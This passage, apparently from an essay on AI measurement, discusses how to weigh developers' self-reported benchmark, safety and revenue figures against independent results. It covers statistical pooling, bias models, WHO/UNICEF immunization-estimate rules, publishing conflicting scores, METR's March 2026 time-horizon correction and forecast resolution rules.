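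A company's motives are more mixed when it says that its model has crossed a danger threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. OpenAI restricted access to the model's full abilities and invited more scrutiny, but it was also claiming to have built an exceptionally capable product. It is preparing models for the cybersecurity market, and a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal about "significant new commercial opportunities" there. Readers can be fairly confident that the model is strong at hacking, but they should be less confident about how strong, since OpenAI also wrote the definition of "Critical".

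It is even harder to tell whether Anthropic benefits more from a higher or a lower figure for the speed of its research. A higher figure would impress investors who expect AI to improve itself, while a lower one would reassure regulators. The statement that research isn't yet twice as fast is therefore little more credible for seeming to go against the company's interests.

### Letting outsiders in

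METR had limited access when it reviewed the February Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it received: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR was able to find weaknesses in the argument, but it couldn't measure the speed-up again because Anthropic had selected the material.

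An embedded evaluator could go further. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators on its own, although it wants the whole industry to take part in any slowdown. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also suggested that other laboratories could publish the same index with third-party validation.

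Validation wouldn't need to take much work. An evaluator could draw 400 work records at random and have people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If they also found that Claude led 26%, the standard error would be √(0.26 × 0.74/400), or 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 26% from 15%. The evaluator would have to draw the sample from the full set of records, because a sample chosen by Anthropic would test only the ratings, not the selection of records.

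*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels that would tell readers how thorough such a check was. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The lowest level might be enough for a share of code, which an auditor can recount from stored records. Incident counts need a higher level, because the main worry is that a company has left incidents out, and an auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company kept.

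These arrangements still depend on the company's consent. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but how useful they are for checking the figures in this section will depend on what auditors have to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan could approve the company without recalculating the share of research that Claude leads.

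## Weighing a self-report against an independent result

An auditor or outside tester sometimes gets a number that differs from the company's. A publisher who needs a single value then has to choose one figure or combine the two, and the published value can depend heavily on the method.

### Check that the figures are comparable

Two scores can disagree only if they come from the same model, the same version of the test, the same harness and the same compute budget. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, average 81.3%, but that average doesn't describe its performance with either harness. Averaging o3's 25% and 10% on FrontierMath would be just as meaningless, because the version OpenAI tested wasn't the one it sold.

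Model versions are easy to confuse because companies reuse names. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from 2024, when Anthropic compared the scores of its new Claude 3 Opus with those OpenAI had published a year earlier for the original GPT-4. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the tests run on both.

Prompts can differ within a single chart. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o gave it 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with a prompt that made the model reason step by step. The rival models in the chart had no such prompt, and without it GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Subtracting the same 1.5 points from other models' step-by-step scores is not a reliable correction, because step-by-step prompts often lowered the scores of PaLM, an older Google model. An adjustment is only safe if someone has tested the same model with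 and without the prompt.

SPAR discards pairs of scores from different editions of a test, such as the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics exams. Publishers shouldn't pool its Bronze pairs either, because their set-ups differ. Scores with no published settings are a harder case, because most scores lack them. A publisher could pool such a score on a multiple-choice test if it disclosed doing so, but not on a test with tools, where the harness matters far more.

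The Particle Data Group, which combines measurements from particle physics experiments, also warned in its 2004 review that the choice of which results to average matters more than the averaging method. The review is quoted by Science 2.0, a science blogging site.

### Four methods on one example

Suppose a developer reports a score of 86% with a standard error of 1.5 points, and an outsider gets 80% with a standard error of 2.5 points, roughly the errors that tests of 535 and 256 questions would give. The two scores pass the comparability test. The testers drew different questions from the same pool, so their random errors are independent.

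The simplest method is to replace the self-report with the independent figure, which gives 80 ± 2.5. This removes any bias on the developer's side but discards the larger sample.

Pooling by inverse variance uses both scores and weights each by 1 divided by its squared standard error:

(86/1.5² + 80/2.5²) / (1/1.5² + 1/2.5²) = 84.4.

The standard error of the weighted average is 1/√(1/1.5² + 1/2.5²), or 1.3 points. The self-report gets 74% of the weight because its standard error is smaller. A developer could therefore increase the weight of its own score by running more questions, however biased that score was.

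The pooled error of 1.3 is also smaller than either of the original errors, even though the two results differ by 6 points. The standard error of the gap is √(1.5² + 2.5²) = 2.9 points, so chance would produce a gap this large only about 4% of the time. If the testers had shared some questions, pooling would help even less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weights give 85.5 ± 1.5, which is no more precise than the self-report alone.

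The Particle Data Group deals with this false precision by widening the error. It adds up the squared distance of each result from the pooled value, in units of that result's standard error:

χ² = (86 − 84.4)²/1.5² + (80 − 84.4)²/2.5² ≈ 4.2.

With *N* results, the scale factor is *S* = √(χ²/(*N* − 1)), which is 2.06 here. Multiplying the pooled error by *S* gives 84.4 ± 2.6. (The group leaves the error alone if *S* is below 1.)

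The PDG scale factor doesn't change the central value. Erler and Ferro-Hernandez (2020), in *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*, propose a different treatment that allows for unknown systematic errors. They explain that physicists can't know independently whether a disagreement comes from chance or a hidden error, or which dataset is at fault. It makes sense to treat the results evenly then. But when a developer's score disagrees with an independent result, there is reason to suspect the developer's figure and to expect it to be too high.

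The scale factor is also crude with only two results. *S* is just the gap divided by its standard error, and it would exceed 1 about a third of the time by chance. When the disagreement is very large, the group's guidelines, again quoted by Science 2.0, allow it not to publish an average. This is good advice for AI scores too, because a 20-point gap probably means that the comparability test missed something.

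The last method models the developer's bias directly:

self-report = true value + bias + noise.

Suppose that developers' scores on this kind of test are on average 2 points too high, and that the bias varies between developers with a standard deviation of 4 points. Subtracting the average bias lowers the self-reported score from 86 to 84, but its error grows to √(1.5² + 4²) = 4.3 points because this developer's bias could be well above or below the average. Pooling 84 ± 4.3 with 80 ± 2.5 gives 81.0 ± 2.2, and the self-report's weight falls from 74% to 26%.

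| Method | Result | Weight of the self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the self-report | 80.0 ± 2.5 | 0% |
| Pool by inverse variance | 84.4 ± 1.3 | 74% |
| Pool and apply the scale factor | 84.4 ± 2.6 | 74% |
| Model the developer's bias | 81.0 ± 2.2 | 26% |

Under the bias model, the best estimate is that 4.6 points of the 6-point gap come from the developer's bias, 0.4 from luck in the developer's test and 1.0 from luck in the outsider's.

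### Where the assumed bias comes from

Two scores can't show how biased the developer is, so the mean and spread have to come from other evidence. They matter a great deal:

| Mean bias | Spread | Weight of the self-report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74% | 84.4 ± 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 83.3 ± 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 82.0 ± 1.8 |
| 0 | 4 | 26% | 81.5 ± 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 81.0 ± 2.2 |
| 5 | 11 | 5% | 80.0 ± 2.4 |

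The row where the mean and spread are both 1 is close to what Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond suggests. The last row uses Donahue's average gap of 5 points and the spread implied by his interval. Someone who trusts Epoch AI's comparison would publish 83.3, and someone who trusts Donahue's would publish 80.0.

For a multiple-choice test, Epoch AI's numbers are better because they come from that kind of test. Donahue's spread is too wide because it includes gaps caused by different set-ups, which the comparability test should already have removed. But seven self-reports is a small sample, and Epoch AI treats its own scores as the baseline, so any systematic error in its testing would look like bias in the developers' scores.

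The best evidence of how much developers overstate their scores would be a set of comparable pairs of self-reported and independent results on the same test, with enough pairs from each developer to judge it separately. The launch post may also help. If the developer says there that it published the best of four runs, and runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the expected overstatement is about 1.5 points.

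### How WHO and UNICEF reconcile vaccination figures

The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, have weighed self-reports against outside evidence since 2000. Governments report the share of infants who received each vaccine, usually calculated by dividing the number of doses given by the number of infants. Household surveys provide a second figure, based on vaccination cards or parents' memories.

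Burton, Kowalski and colleagues (2012), in *A Formal Representation of the WHO and UNICEF Estimates of National Immunization*, turned the agencies' rules into a computer program. It begins by filtering the data. For example, it drops reports of 100% or more, unexplained jumps from one year to the next, and surveys of fewer than 300 children. If both a report and a survey remain for the same year, the main rule applies:

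- If the two figures are less than 10 percentage points apart, the estimate is the government's figure.
- Otherwise, the estimate is the survey's figure.

In a worked example for Egypt, a reported figure of 97% and a survey result of 93.5% lead to an estimate of 97%. If the survey result were 85%, the estimate would be 85%. Experts can override the program if they record their reasons. They accepted that Rwanda's coverage fell to 23% in 1994, the year of the genocide, although another institute's statistical model gave 89.4%.

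WHO and UNICEF never average a government's report of immunization coverage with a survey result. When the two seriously disagree, the agencies prefer the survey because the reports have a specific fault, according to *Description of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage compliance*. Governments often have the number of infants wrong, for instance because of an old census, and a survey doesn't need that number. An AI publisher who copies this rule should have a similarly specific reason to prefer the independent result, such as the developer not disclosing the harness it used.

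Each estimate also gets a grade of confidence from 1 to 3. Three sources can support it: the government's report, a recalculation with the UN's own population figures, and a survey from within two years. An estimate supported by all three gets a 3. A 2 means at least one source supports it and none contradicts it, and a 1 means at least one contradicts it. The grade doesn't account for the quality of the data, so three poor sources that agree would still earn a 3.

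The strongest criticisms of the method came from its designers. In *WHO and UNICEF estimates of national infant immunization coverage*, Burton, Monasch and colleagues (2009) said they had no theoretical basis for choosing the rules and had not validated them. They thought a typical estimate could be wrong by 3 to 20 points. They also noted that governments' own immunisation staff often run one of the main types of survey, so survey figures aren't always independent.

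The 10-point limit means that a tiny difference in a survey result can sharply change the estimate. If a government reports 97%, a survey result of 87.1% leaves the estimate at 97%, while 86.9% cuts it to 86.9%. The limit is also too loose near the top of the scale, as the agencies acknowledge. Figures of 97% and 88% count as agreement, although the first implies that 3% of children lack the vaccine and the second implies 12%, four times as many.

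For the invented AI scores, the rule would give 86, the highest result of any method. With a limit of 1.96 standard errors of the gap, or 5.7 points, it would give 80. A limit based on standard errors suits benchmarks better because it adjusts to the number of questions, but the result would still change abruptly when the gap crosses the limit.

Surveys are infrequent, so the agencies also use them to correct reports from nearby years. They set no time limit on these corrections, so a 2005 survey could still affect the estimate for 2018. The equivalent for AI would be to subtract the gap between the developer's score and the independent result for one model from the developer's score for the next. That might be reasonable for an update measured with the same test and harness, but it would be very risky for a new model a year later.

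Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease project object that the rule corrects a report only when a survey exists for the same year and differs by at least 10 percentage points. They argue in *Measuring routine childhood vaccination coverage in 204 countries and territories, 1980–2019* that statistical models can track trends in reporting bias and quantify their uncertainty. But here too, the choice of data can matter more than the method. For Equatorial Guinea in 1990, WHO and UNICEF estimated 77% and a statistical model gave 12.5%, because the modellers had excluded two surveys that the agencies accepted.

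The newest alternative is a version of the bias model. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Approaches for Combining Information From Multiple Data Sources* (Utazi, Jochem and colleagues, 2026) treats each source as the true coverage plus that source's own bias and noise, and doesn't assume that surveys are correct. Its estimates are usually close to the official ones, with a median difference of 1.9 points.

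The model still depends on judgement. Utazi and colleagues gave surveys extra weight by capping how much noise the model could attribute to them. For Africa, the estimated noise was almost exactly at the cap, and the model fitted the data better in all six world regions without the cap. The surveys' extra weight therefore came from expert opinion that they are more reliable, not from the data. A critic can change the cap and see how much the estimates move, which is an advantage over the 10-point rule.

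### The case for and against a default discount

A publisher may have reason to mark down every self-report, even without evidence against that developer. Developers gain from high scores and, as Chan describes, pick the tests, prompts and rival scores that make their own models look best. Governments have similar reasons to report high vaccination coverage, and Cutts, Claquin and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage*, agree that administrative figures are greatly inflated in many countries.

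A discount matters most when no outsider has run the test, which is true of most published scores. With a mean bias of 2 and a spread of 4, the full 2 points are subtracted from a lone self-report of 86, giving 84 ± 4.3. If there is also an outside score of 80, raising the mean bias from 0 to 2 lowers the combined estimate only from 81.5 to 81.0.

On the other side, developers usually know best how to get good performance from their models, so the outside score may be too low. Vaccination surveys can have the same problem. *Estimation of Ethiopia’s immunization coverage* describes children whose records researchers later found at health facilities. For these children, parents' memories had understated coverage by 30 points. (Children with records may not be typical, since those without them are more likely to have missed the vaccine.)

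The bias model can also allow for weak elicitation. Suppose outsiders' scores are on average 3 points too low, with a spread of 3. The independent 80 becomes 83 ± 3.9, and pooling it with the developer's corrected 84 ± 4.3 gives 83.5 ± 2.9, which is 2.5 points higher than without this allowance. Agreement among several outsiders wouldn't rule out weak elicitation if they all used the same poor harness.

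A fixed discount also doesn't help if developers mislead mainly by choosing which results to report. Chan thinks specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct", even when the headline is misleading. Subtracting 2 points from an accurate score makes it wrong, and doesn't account for the unflattering tests the developer left out. It would also reward cheating, because a developer that added 2 points would end up with the right score, while an honest one would end up 2 points too low.

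By default, a publisher does better to widen the error on a self-reported score than to subtract a fixed amount, and it can narrow that error when the developer discloses enough for others to repeat the test. In the example, a mean bias of 0 and a spread of 4 give 81.5. If full disclosure reduced the spread to 1, the result would be 83.9, so a developer with an accurate score would gain from publishing its settings. A publisher should subtract a mean bias only if comparable pairs from the same kind of test support it.

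### Capability, safety and commercial claims

Which figure to use for a capability claim depends on the purpose. A buyer comparing models needs outside scores from a common harness, and should ideally test the models on their own tasks, as Chan recommends. Someone assessing what a model could do when used skilfully should use the highest score that others can reproduce. If a developer shows that its model can solve 86% of the problems with a good harness, an outsider's score of 80% doesn't disprove that claim. Pooling the two scores would hide the difference that a better harness makes. This reasoning fails if the model memorised the answers, so contamination is the main thing to check.

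Safety claims need more caution because developers often gain from low scores. If a developer wants to show that its model is too weak to be dangerous, its reported score may be too low, and any correction should raise it. The choice of statistics can also make a risk look smaller. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of planning a biological attack, and reported no statistically significant effect. According to Chan, OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests and set a standard of evidence five times as strict. He argues that the stages belong to one task, and that the combined effect was significant. The stricter standard sensibly guards against false alarms when someone tests many unrelated claims, but here it made a real danger easier to miss.

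Pooling a developer's results with an outsider's can understate a failure rate. Suppose a developer attacks its own model's safeguards 300 times without success, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. An outsider with better attacks succeeds 3 times in 100. Pooling gives 3 in 400, or 0.75%, but the two tests measured resistance to different attacks. The outsider's 3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%, is the better guide to what a capable attacker could do. Before relying on that figure, the publisher should check that the outsider attacked the version on sale with its usual safeguards switched on. A developer's report of a failure deserves more weight than its report of finding none, because admitting a failure is against its interest.

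A company's audited accounts should replace its earlier figure for the same quantity and period. They can't replace a run rate, which measures the rate of sales at a particular time. Averaging Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 with its revenue for that year would give $6.8 billion, which was neither its annual revenue nor its rate of sales at the end of the year.

Until a company publishes its accounts, its record is the best guide to how much to widen the margin of error on its figures. Anthropic's past run rates have matched its later accounts well after adjusting for growth, so a new run rate needs only a small allowance for error. OpenAI's two conflicting figures for late September fail the comparability test because nobody has published a definition for the higher one. A publisher should use the $50 billion figure from OpenAI's chief financial officer and leave the $70 billion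 figure from unnamed sources out of any average.

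## Publishing figures that disagree

After weighing two conflicting figures, a publisher still has to decide what to show readers. For example, Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%. Both figures are measured, and Epoch AI attributes the gap to test settings but can't say which ones.

### Four ways to show two numbers

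| Option | What readers see | What it hides | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One headline figure, chosen by a rule | 55% | That the developer got 65% | Readers of rankings and long time series |
| Both figures | 65% from Anthropic, 55% from Epoch AI | Neither score, but readers have to choose | Buyers and researchers who will check the settings |
| A range | 55–65% | Who got which score | Anyone who only needs to know if a score clears a threshold |
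| A pooled value | 60%, with equal weights | The disagreement itself | Analysts combining tests with the same set-up |

A single headline figure is the easiest option to read and the easiest to manipulate. A publisher should write down its rule for choosing between the scores before seeing them, because otherwise it can pick the one that fits its story. The obvious rule, using the independent score where one exists and the developer's score otherwise, can distort a trend. If Anthropic had reported 68% for its next model and no outsider had tested it, the chart would show a gain of 13 points, from 55% to 68%, although Anthropic's own scores would have risen by only 3 points.

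A better rule is to take every point in a chart from one tester using one method. The chart would then show 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, using the Standard harness, and a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure. Some models will be missing under this rule. METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. A chart of METR's results could have a flat stretch because METR lacked time to test the best models, even if progress hadn't slowed.

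Publishing both figures avoids this problem, but the two numbers look equally trustworthy even if only one tester disclosed its settings. Publishing both also takes up a lot of space. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* counts 264 models and 59 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and few people could read a chart with two or three values for each model.

Readers can easily mistake a range for a confidence interval, but the 55–65% here only spans two scores. Epoch AI's own 95% interval runs from 49% to 61%, so the true success rate under its settings could be below 55%. More data should usually make an estimate more precise, whereas another tester's score can only widen the range or leave it unchanged. A range works best when both ends lead to the same decision. A buyer who needs a score of at least 50% can ignore the disagreement, but one who needs 60% has to find out which settings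 match their own use.

Neither tester got the pooled score of 60%. Pooling makes sense when the set-ups match, and these don't. The ECI is a more defensible example, since it combines Epoch AI's own tests with public leaderboards and, for some older benchmarks, developers' reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick their results, but argues that its own tests and the leaderboards reduce this bias because their results are published whether or not they are flattering. That is a good argument for including them, but the final index value doesn't show how much a particular model gained from its developer's reports. Readers can check this only if the separate scores remain available.

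When scores disagree, a developer that reported the higher one has a reason to prefer a range or a pooled value, because both bring the published number closer to its own. The best default for a public tracker is to chart headline figures from one tester and list every score in an accompanying table.

### CAISI's report on GLM-5.2

CAISI uses a good layout for disagreements in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The four main parts cover overall capabilities, cybersecurity, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards. Each opens with a three-row summary:

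- CAISI's overall assessment
- CAISI's results
- The developer's self-reported results

For overall capabilities, the third row quotes Z.ai's claims about coding, followed directly by a comment from CAISI. CAISI accepts that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but adds that it did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI created. In the other three parts, the row records that the developer reported no results.

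Because CAISI keeps its assessment separate from its results, a reader can accept the scores and still disagree with the conclusion. The "did not self-report" entries are also useful, because an empty cell could mean that Z.ai published nothing, that CAISI didn't look for a figure, or that the test didn't apply.

CAISI's appendix gives scores for five models on nine benchmarks, but it has no column for the developers' own scores and would be better with one. CAISI says it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, but readers can't see from the appendix how close the scores were.

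The entries for missing results also need a date, because a developer can publish results later. The cover date of 8 July 2026 isn't enough, since the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July.

### A record for each figure

A publisher can avoid most of these problems by storing a separate record for every score, even when two scores are for the same model and test. The table shows such records for the conflicting Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores.

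| Field | Developer's score | Outside score |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 65 | 55 |
| Unit | Percentage of questions correct | Percentage of questions correct |
| Data class | Measured | Measured |
| Interval | Epoch AI quotes none | ± 3 points, one standard error |
| Source | Anthropic, as quoted by Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| Relation to developer | Self-report | Independent |
| Model version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 |
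| Test version | GPQA Diamond | GPQA Diamond |
| Harness and settings | Epoch AI gives none for this score | Inspect software, step-by-step prompt without examples, default temperature, empty system prompt, mean of 16 runs |
| Date | 22 October 2024, the model's release | Not given beside the score |
| Revision note | No revision recorded; conflicts with Epoch AI's 55% | No revision recorded; Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings |

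To resolve the conflict, someone could look for the missing prompt and temperature that Anthropic used, then rerun the test with them. If the score rises to about 65%, the settings explain the gap.

The source field should say when a figure is second-hand, as Anthropic's 65% is here, so that readers would know where to look if Epoch AI had copied the number wrongly. The interval field has to name the type of interval, because "± 3" could also mean a 95% interval. A publisher could use the party labels from *Evaluation Cards* for the relation field.

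A missing result can have its own record, with an empty value, a note that the developer reported nothing, and the date someone checked. When the developer reports a score, the publisher adds a new record and keeps the old one.

### METR's correction of March 2026

A vintage is a dated version of a figure. Statistical agencies keep old vintages so that people can see what was known at the time of a decision, and AI figures now change often enough that their old vintages need to be kept too.

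On 20 February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its time-horizon chart. Eleven days later it corrected a mistake that affected all its measurements. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software that fitted each model's success curve had penalised steep slopes, so every curve was slightly too flat.

The flatter curve moved the 50% point to longer tasks for strong models, which succeed at most of METR's tasks, and tended to move it to shorter tasks for weak models. The correction therefore cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, so multiplying every value in an old copy of the data by 0.8 would not correct it.

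Horizons at 80% success moved the other way. With a 50% horizon of *h* and a slope of *β*, the 80% horizon is

*h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose the correct 50% horizon is 12 hours and the correct slope is 0.6, which give an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. If the penalty changed them to 14 hours and 0.5, the 80% horizon would fall to 53 minutes. The same mistake would make the model look better on the 50% horizon and worse on the 80% horizon.

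METR was right to restate the whole series, even though a 20% cut is small compared with the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours). The error pushed the strongest models' horizons in the same direction, so it would not average out in a trend. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, a 20% cut equals about 42 days of progress.

METR also tried other reasonable ways to calculate the horizons. A version with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It gives a horizon of about 8.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 12 hours in the published series. Allowing for errors in the human task times might lower the published figure by 25–40%, though METR can't rule out no change or a cut of up to 60%.

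METR described these alternatives without changing the published series, which was sensible. A publisher should correct a clear mistake at once, but if it switched methods whenever another looked slightly better, readers could no longer tell whether the figures changed because AI had progressed or because the method had changed. The alternatives should stay in a note beside the series until one of them is clearly better.

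### When to restate and when to mark a break

A publisher should restate a series if it can apply the new calculation to the old results. If the test has changed and nobody has rerun the older models on the new version, the publisher should mark a break and start a new series.

METR did the second in January 2026, when it enlarged its task suite. Its page still offers both versions, Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post. The main improvement was reduced uncertainty, which the central values alone don't show. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central value to 2.3 times, or from about 21 hours to 12.

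Epoch AI treats the corrected version of FrontierMath as a new benchmark. Its index uses both versions, and the names of the earlier sets include "v1, old". Putting the version in the name works well because people who copy a score usually copy the name too.

Artificial Analysis (2026) restated its Intelligence Index in August, after replacing the AI graders on three tests and updating another test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7. After a restatement like this, comparing one model's old score with another's new score could produce an error larger than the gap between them. The old scores are worth keeping only for comparison with each other.

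One component of the index, AA-Briefcase, follows a different policy. This test of office work rates models by head-to-head comparisons, and the ratings can change as more models take part. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the index uses each model's rating from the day it joined. Otherwise, a later change of 100 rating points would move the index by 0.75 points. Freezing the rating prevents this, but the rating on a model's page can then differ from the one used in its index score.

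Even a tiny revision can matter, as with the launch score for ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026 ARC Prize's paper gave the best result as 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision gave 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September is about 62 points higher than either figure, but it is 169 times the first and 125 times the second. A publisher who expresses gains from very small scores as multiples should state which version of the starting score was used, or preferably give the gain in points.

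### The Capabilities Index becomes Bayesian

Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI on 4 November 2026. The summary in its *Our latest work* gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the two reasons.

A Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of values instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that an AI model's published score is the average of its plausible values and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two AI models, an analyst can count how often each one leads across the sets. If one leads in 80% of them, it has an 80% chance of being better, given the Bayesian model's assumptions. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is less informative, because errors in the estimated difficulty of shared benchmarks affect both scores.

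Epoch AI could recalculate every score from its stored benchmark results, so the change was a restatement. But old and new intervals should not appear on the same chart. In September, for example, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. A wider new interval would not mean that Epoch AI now knows less about o1.

The scale itself also depends on the calculation. If *C* is a model's ability in the raw units of the calculation, its index score is

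130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*ₛ) / (*C*ɢ − *C*ₛ),

where *C*ₛ is the ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and *C*ɢ that of GPT-5. This sets the two models at exactly 130 and 150. They have no interval, so a chart could give the impression that Epoch AI knows their abilities perfectly. In fact, any uncertainty about them becomes part of the other models' intervals.

New results for the two fixed models can therefore change the other models' scores. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September, 16 points above GPT-5. If new data widened the raw gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10% but left GPT-6 Astra's raw lead over GPT-5 unchanged, GPT-6 Astra's score would fall to 150 + 16/1.1, or 164.5, without being retested.

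### How labels get lost

A carefully labelled figure can lose its label when someone reuses it. Artificial Analysis has labelled some index scores on its website as estimates, with a note that an independent evaluation is forthcoming. A researcher studying algorithmic progress found that the company's API did not clearly include this label. The researcher couldn't tell which scores were estimates, so the study treated all the scores the same way.

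A commenter objected that the early parts of the trend lines came from a source nobody knew anything about. The researcher agreed that this could be a significant problem but said the scores looked reasonable and the results were similar for models released since July 2024, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself. Rerunning the analysis without most of the doubtful scores was the right check. It supports the recent trend but can't show whether the older estimates were accurate.

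Artificial Analysis was still publishing such estimates in November 2026, according to Raschka (2026), who runs a gallery of language-model designs. If a model's page gives an estimate while an independent evaluation is pending, his gallery records that estimate as the total score. His description of the method doesn't mention marking these scores separately, so someone who copies them may not know which are estimates.

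The gallery handles versions much better. Raschka stores the date of each download and keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the index in separate fields. A model without a version 5.0 score gets "N/A", even if it has an older one. On 2 November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a version 5.0 total, so the rest had no score to compare on that version. But filling the gaps with old scores would have produced a ranking based on two different sets of tests.

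Warnings in footnotes can also get lost. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report repeated DeepSeek V4 Pro's partly imputed score of 32 and kept the warning, two asterisks that refer to a note below the table. Readers will see the asterisks, but a program that converts the column to numbers may strip them and store 32 as an ordinary score. The data class should therefore have its own column, and the program should require a value in it.

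Labels can also change meaning. In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined the confidence field in its models database using 90% intervals, according to its *Changelog*. A "Confident" label in an earlier file may not mean that the value is within a factor of three, so a saved label needs a date.

### Markers, lines and shading

A chart has room for only a few labels, so publishers use hollow markers, dashed lines and shading instead. None of these has a fixed meaning, so the legend has to explain every symbol. CAISI uses open circles for models that were not at the frontier when they came out, while another publisher might use them for estimates.

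Data class and provenance also need different visual features. If hollow markers meant both "estimated" and "self-reported", readers couldn't identify a developer's measured score. A workable set of conventions would be:

- Solid markers for measured values and hollow ones for estimates.
- Circles for independent figures and triangles for self-reports.
- A solid trend line within the data and a dashed one beyond it.
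- An upward arrow on a lower bound, such as Claude Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours".
- A vertical line where the test or method changed, with no trend line across it.

Error bars cause the most confusion. CAISI's charts of capability over time show 95% intervals, but its benchmark charts show one standard error. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that the shorter bars can make two models look clearly different when they aren't. Epoch AI uses one standard error for benchmark scores and 90% intervals for the ECI. For a score with a standard error of 3 points, the bars are ± 3 for one standard error, ± 4.9 for a 90% interval and ± 5.9 for a 95% interval.

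Shaded bands on charts are just as ambiguous. The band in CAISI's charts shows where the trend line could plausibly lie, so a new model can fall outside it without the trend having changed.

### Which source settles a forecast

When sources disagree, the choice of source can decide who wins on a forecasting site. Each question therefore needs a resolution rule, preferably one that names the publisher, the version of the figure, and the date someone will look it up.

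Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, where users bet play money on ranges such as 160–165 and 165–170, has a fairly careful settlement rule. The question settles on the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December. If Epoch AI changes its method, the person settling the question uses the latest official scores, but may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous if their meaning has changed.

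The November change made this clause important. The Bayesian version still uses the same two models to set the scale, so the scores probably mean the same as before. But if the top score fell from 166 to 164.5, as in the example above, the result would move to a different range. Someone who bet on 165–170 could then lose in December even though September's figures put the top score in that range.

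The choice of publisher can matter even more. If a 2024 question had been whether the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score at least 60% on GPQA Diamond, the answer would have been "yes" using Anthropic's figure of 65% and "no" using Epoch AI's 55%. Naming the publisher isn't always enough. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, so a question with a threshold of 90% would also have to name the harness.

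Anyone using a revised figure also has to choose between the first published value and the latest one. If METR's correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by the full 20%, the earlier value was about 15 hours. In that case, a question about whether any model would reach 13 hours by the end of February 2026 would have resolved as "yes" on the closing date and "no" three days later.

The same correction affects how people grade forecasts that have no formal rule. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours. A horizon of 15 hours would have put Claude Opus 4.6 at the 20th percentile in February, which would suggest that the forecast was too cautious, but the corrected horizon of 12 hours was about three hours below it.

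Using the first published figure lets a site pay out quickly, but it also rewards people for predicting a publisher's mistakes. For AI indicators, a better rule would be to wait a month after the closing date and then use the latest figure calculated with the method named in the question. A month would have been long enough to include METR's correction. If the publisher has stopped using that method, the site should use the last version of the data that was calculated with it, which is possible only if someone has kept a copy.
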